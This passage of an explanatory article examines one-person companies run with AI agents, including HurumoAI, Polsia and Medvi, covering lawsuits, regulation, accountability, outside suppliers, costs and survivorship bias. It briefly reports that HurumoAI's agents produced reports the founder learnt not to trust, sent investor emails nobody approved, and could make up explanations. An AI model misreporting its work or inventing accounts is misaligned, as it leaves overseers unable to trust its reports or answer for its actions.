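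**The lawsuits** made allegations that the plaintiffs had not yet proved when Buntz wrote. In November 2025, a customer who had bought tirzepatide tablets through Medvi sued OpenLoop and a pharmacy, but not Medvi, claiming there was no evidence that the body could absorb the drug in that form. In March 2026, another plaintiff sued Medvi over junk emails that affiliates had allegedly sent. The plaintiff seeks $1,000 an email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. At one email each, that is at least $100 million, more than the company's reported profit for 2025. In an earlier case about unwanted calls or messages, Medvi failed to appear in court, and the plaintiff later dropped the claim.

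Having only two employees does not fully explain all this. On 3 March the FDA announced warning letters to 30 telehealth companies over similar drugs, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reported 25 more letters in June. Many of those companies presumably had ordinary staffs. But a small company with AI tools and paid affiliates can put out thousands of adverts without employing anyone to read them first.

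AI may also deserve less credit for Medvi's growth than the Times article suggested. US law generally bans compounded copies of approved drugs but makes exceptions, including during shortages. In December 2024 and February 2025, the FDA declared an end to the shortages of Medvi's two main weight-loss ingredients. Many sellers then began adding vitamins and calling the result personalised. Medvi was selling scarce, expensive drugs more cheaply through an exception that regulators were narrowing, which a company with a larger staff could also have done.

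### Who decided, and who answered?

The founders kept control of the goals in all three companies, but their control over approvals and checks was much weaker.

| Question | HurumoAI | Polsia | Medvi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goals? | Ratliff | Broca for Polsia, and each customer for their own business | Gallagher |
| Who approved? | Often nobody, as with the emails to investors | Broca for difficult decisions, while agents grant refunds | OpenLoop's clinicians for prescriptions; affiliates apparently published some adverts unreviewed |
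| Who checked? | Ratliff, once he had learnt not to trust the reports | Customers, from the nightly email | Reporters and the FDA exposed the main problems |
| Who answered for harm? | Ratliff | Broca, by text message | Medvi to the FDA; OpenLoop and a pharmacy to the customer who sued |

Ratliff wanted the agents to be responsible for a presentation to investors, so he sent it exactly as they had written it. The agents were responsible in the sense that they had been given the task. But if an investor annoyed by the email asked for an explanation, Kyle, one of the agents, could make one up, so only Ratliff could really answer for the presentation.

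Even with two employees, Medvi had the problem of many hands, because responsibility was divided among different people. Medvi blamed an affiliate for the website, left prescriptions to OpenLoop's clinicians, and posted a notice on its own site saying it didn't guarantee the accuracy of AI-generated material.

### The people who aren't on the payroll

A company's number of employees is a poor measure of how many people do its work. Medvi's reported revenue and profit imply costs of about $336 million in 2025. Two salaries can't account for much of that, so most of it must have gone to others, including pharmacies, clinicians, advertising platforms and the contract engineers and account managers whom the Times mentioned. If only a tenth of the $336 million paid for people's work, at $100,000 a year each, that would equal 336 full-time jobs.

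Broca told Garfinkle that he relies on an outsourced "virtual team", with a law firm acting as his general counsel and another company looking after the infrastructure for his agents. He likes that these suppliers want Polsia to grow as large as possible. That makes them eager to help, but a supplier that earns more as Polsia grows also has less reason to advise him to slow down.

HurumoAI depended on Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and published AI researcher, who helped connect several platforms into a system the agents could use. Most shopkeepers don't have such a person to help them. Ratliff also needed platforms to allow his agents. LinkedIn doesn't allow automated users and soon banned every agent except Kyle, who made more than 300 connections. LinkedIn's marketing department invited Kyle to speak by video to over 500 employees, and the company banned him the next day. A small firm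 whose agent finds customers through one platform can lose access just as suddenly, and has little power to negotiate.

A supplier's failure can also harm the company's own customers. In January 2026 a hacker broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. OpenLoop confirmed that the breach affected at least 68,160 people in Texas alone. OpenLoop serves many other sellers, and Buntz doesn't report how many of the patients were Medvi's. Medvi's customers had to trust OpenLoop with their medical details, though many had probably never heard of it. The shop's owner has the same problem on a smaller scale with whoever runs the payment account.

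### Running costs, and founders who hired or stopped

Agents can cost more to run than a customer pays, because developers usually charge for how much work a model does, while a subscription brings in the same amount every month. Broca said he was losing money on many customers when Polsia ran on Anthropic's Claude. If a customer pays $49 a month and their agents use $60 of computing, the company loses $11, and it loses more if the agents do more work. Broca switched to open-source models from China, which are free to download but still need computers to run on. The switch also gave thousands of customers a different model, which they may not have tested on their own work first.

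Other founders in the Wall Street Journal article had more ordinary results. Troy Johnston, who lives in Florida, runs an app that helps people use their credit card benefits. He has no employees and makes about $3,000 a month in profit. He worries that anyone could copy the app, since AI would make writing it as easy for them as it was for him.

Claire Vo, a technology executive in San Francisco, began coding a product-planning app with ChatGPT in late 2023 and charged $1 a month for it. She worked alone for nine months, then made her first hire, an engineer, even though software is the field where agents are usually thought to be most useful. The company now has 100,000 users and expects a seven-figure profit this year. AI handles its marketing, sales and customer support. Vo also credits her contacts and reputation in the industry, and thinks people overestimate how easy AI makes it.

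Ahmad, the former Verizon employee, set up a coaching and consulting business and used AI, which he called "my chief of staff", for his business plan and marketing. The business faded within months, for reasons the article doesn't explain, and he now works for a utility company.

### Which companies people hear about

Ahmad's story is unusual only because a newspaper reported it. Successful founders publicise their companies to sell products and impress investors, while most people whose businesses fail go back to work without announcing it. Judging a group only by the members that lasted is called survivorship bias, and it affects nearly everything known about one-person companies. Suppose 100,000 people start solo businesses with AI and one in a thousand reaches $1 million in revenue. Reporters could interview 100 successful founders, and readers could easily forget the other 99,900 people.

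Stripe's count has the same weakness, because it starts from the operators who passed $1 million. It may also miss founders who did well and then hired someone, as Vo did, because they are no longer solo operators. To learn a founder's chances of success, researchers would have to follow everyone who started in a particular month, including those who hired and those who gave up. There are many founders to follow, since a San Francisco accelerator that gives solo technology founders money and advice recently received 4,500 applications for ten places.

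Many of the revenue figures also come from the founders themselves. In March 2026 Broca posted that Polsia's revenue run rate, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $4.5 million, and he later claimed nearly $10 million. Garfinkle, who covers startups for Fortune, wrote that she is sceptical of all such claims. Fanatical Futurist (2026) checked the larger figure against Polsia's price of $49 a month. About 7,600 customers would bring in around $4.5 million a year at that price, so more than half of the run rate had to come from something else, such as extra tasks and advertising fees. With 10,000 customers, subscriptions would still bring in only $5.9 million a year.

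That doesn't make the claim false, and investors willing to put in $30 million probably looked at the accounts. But fees for extra tasks may be less dependable than subscriptions. A run rate also assumes that customers stay. If 10% cancelled each month and nobody replaced them, fewer than three in ten would be left after a year. The company opened in December 2025, so it hasn't had time to show how many will stay.

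Having only one worker can itself become advertising for a company. Broca told Garfinkle that people's enthusiasm had made working alone "almost like an odd performance", in which he wanted to see how far he could go. A founder with that audience has a reason to use a law firm or a contractor for work that another company would hire someone to do. The business would still be described as a one-person company, even if it relied on as much human work as the other company.

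Medvi's revenue figures have better support than Polsia's because journalists saw Medvi's accounts. But the accounts don't show whether the adverts that brought in the money were truthful. To judge whether the business model works, a reader needs to know both the revenue and whether the adverts were truthful, along with the number of refunds, complaints and lost customers, which founders seldom publish.

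### What founders gain by working alone

Despite these doubts, the founders describe real advantages, including being able to start at once. Ratliff, who set up a magazine and software company more than 15 years ago, had to wait a couple of years after having the idea until he met a programmer and a designer who could build it. He thinks someone with such an idea can now get a rough version working without them. Ahmad's months of failure were hard on him, but he found out quickly that he was failing and had no staff to lay off.

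Another advantage is control. Broca likes making whatever decisions he wants, and says that "compromises make lukewarm results". A sole founder can drop a bad product quickly, without having to persuade a partner. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, sole control works best when the founder also bears the losses, as Johnston does. It works less well at Medvi and Polsia, because a misleading advert could harm a Medvi patient and Polsia's customers have their own businesses at stake.

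Working alone can also be unpleasant. Ratliff found agents easier to manage than people because he didn't have to care how he treated them, but he didn't think that was healthy, and he shouted at them more than he had at any adult in years. He also found it lonely to work with agents, which had no lives outside work and didn't tell him he was wrong unless he asked.

The strongest argument for running a company alone with AI is cost, especially for small companies. Broca says he has saved millions in salaries. Johnston's case is closer to what a shopkeeper might hope for. AI wrote the code for his app. If he had to pay a programmer $8,000 a month instead, his $3,000 monthly profit would become a $5,000 loss, and the app probably wouldn't exist.
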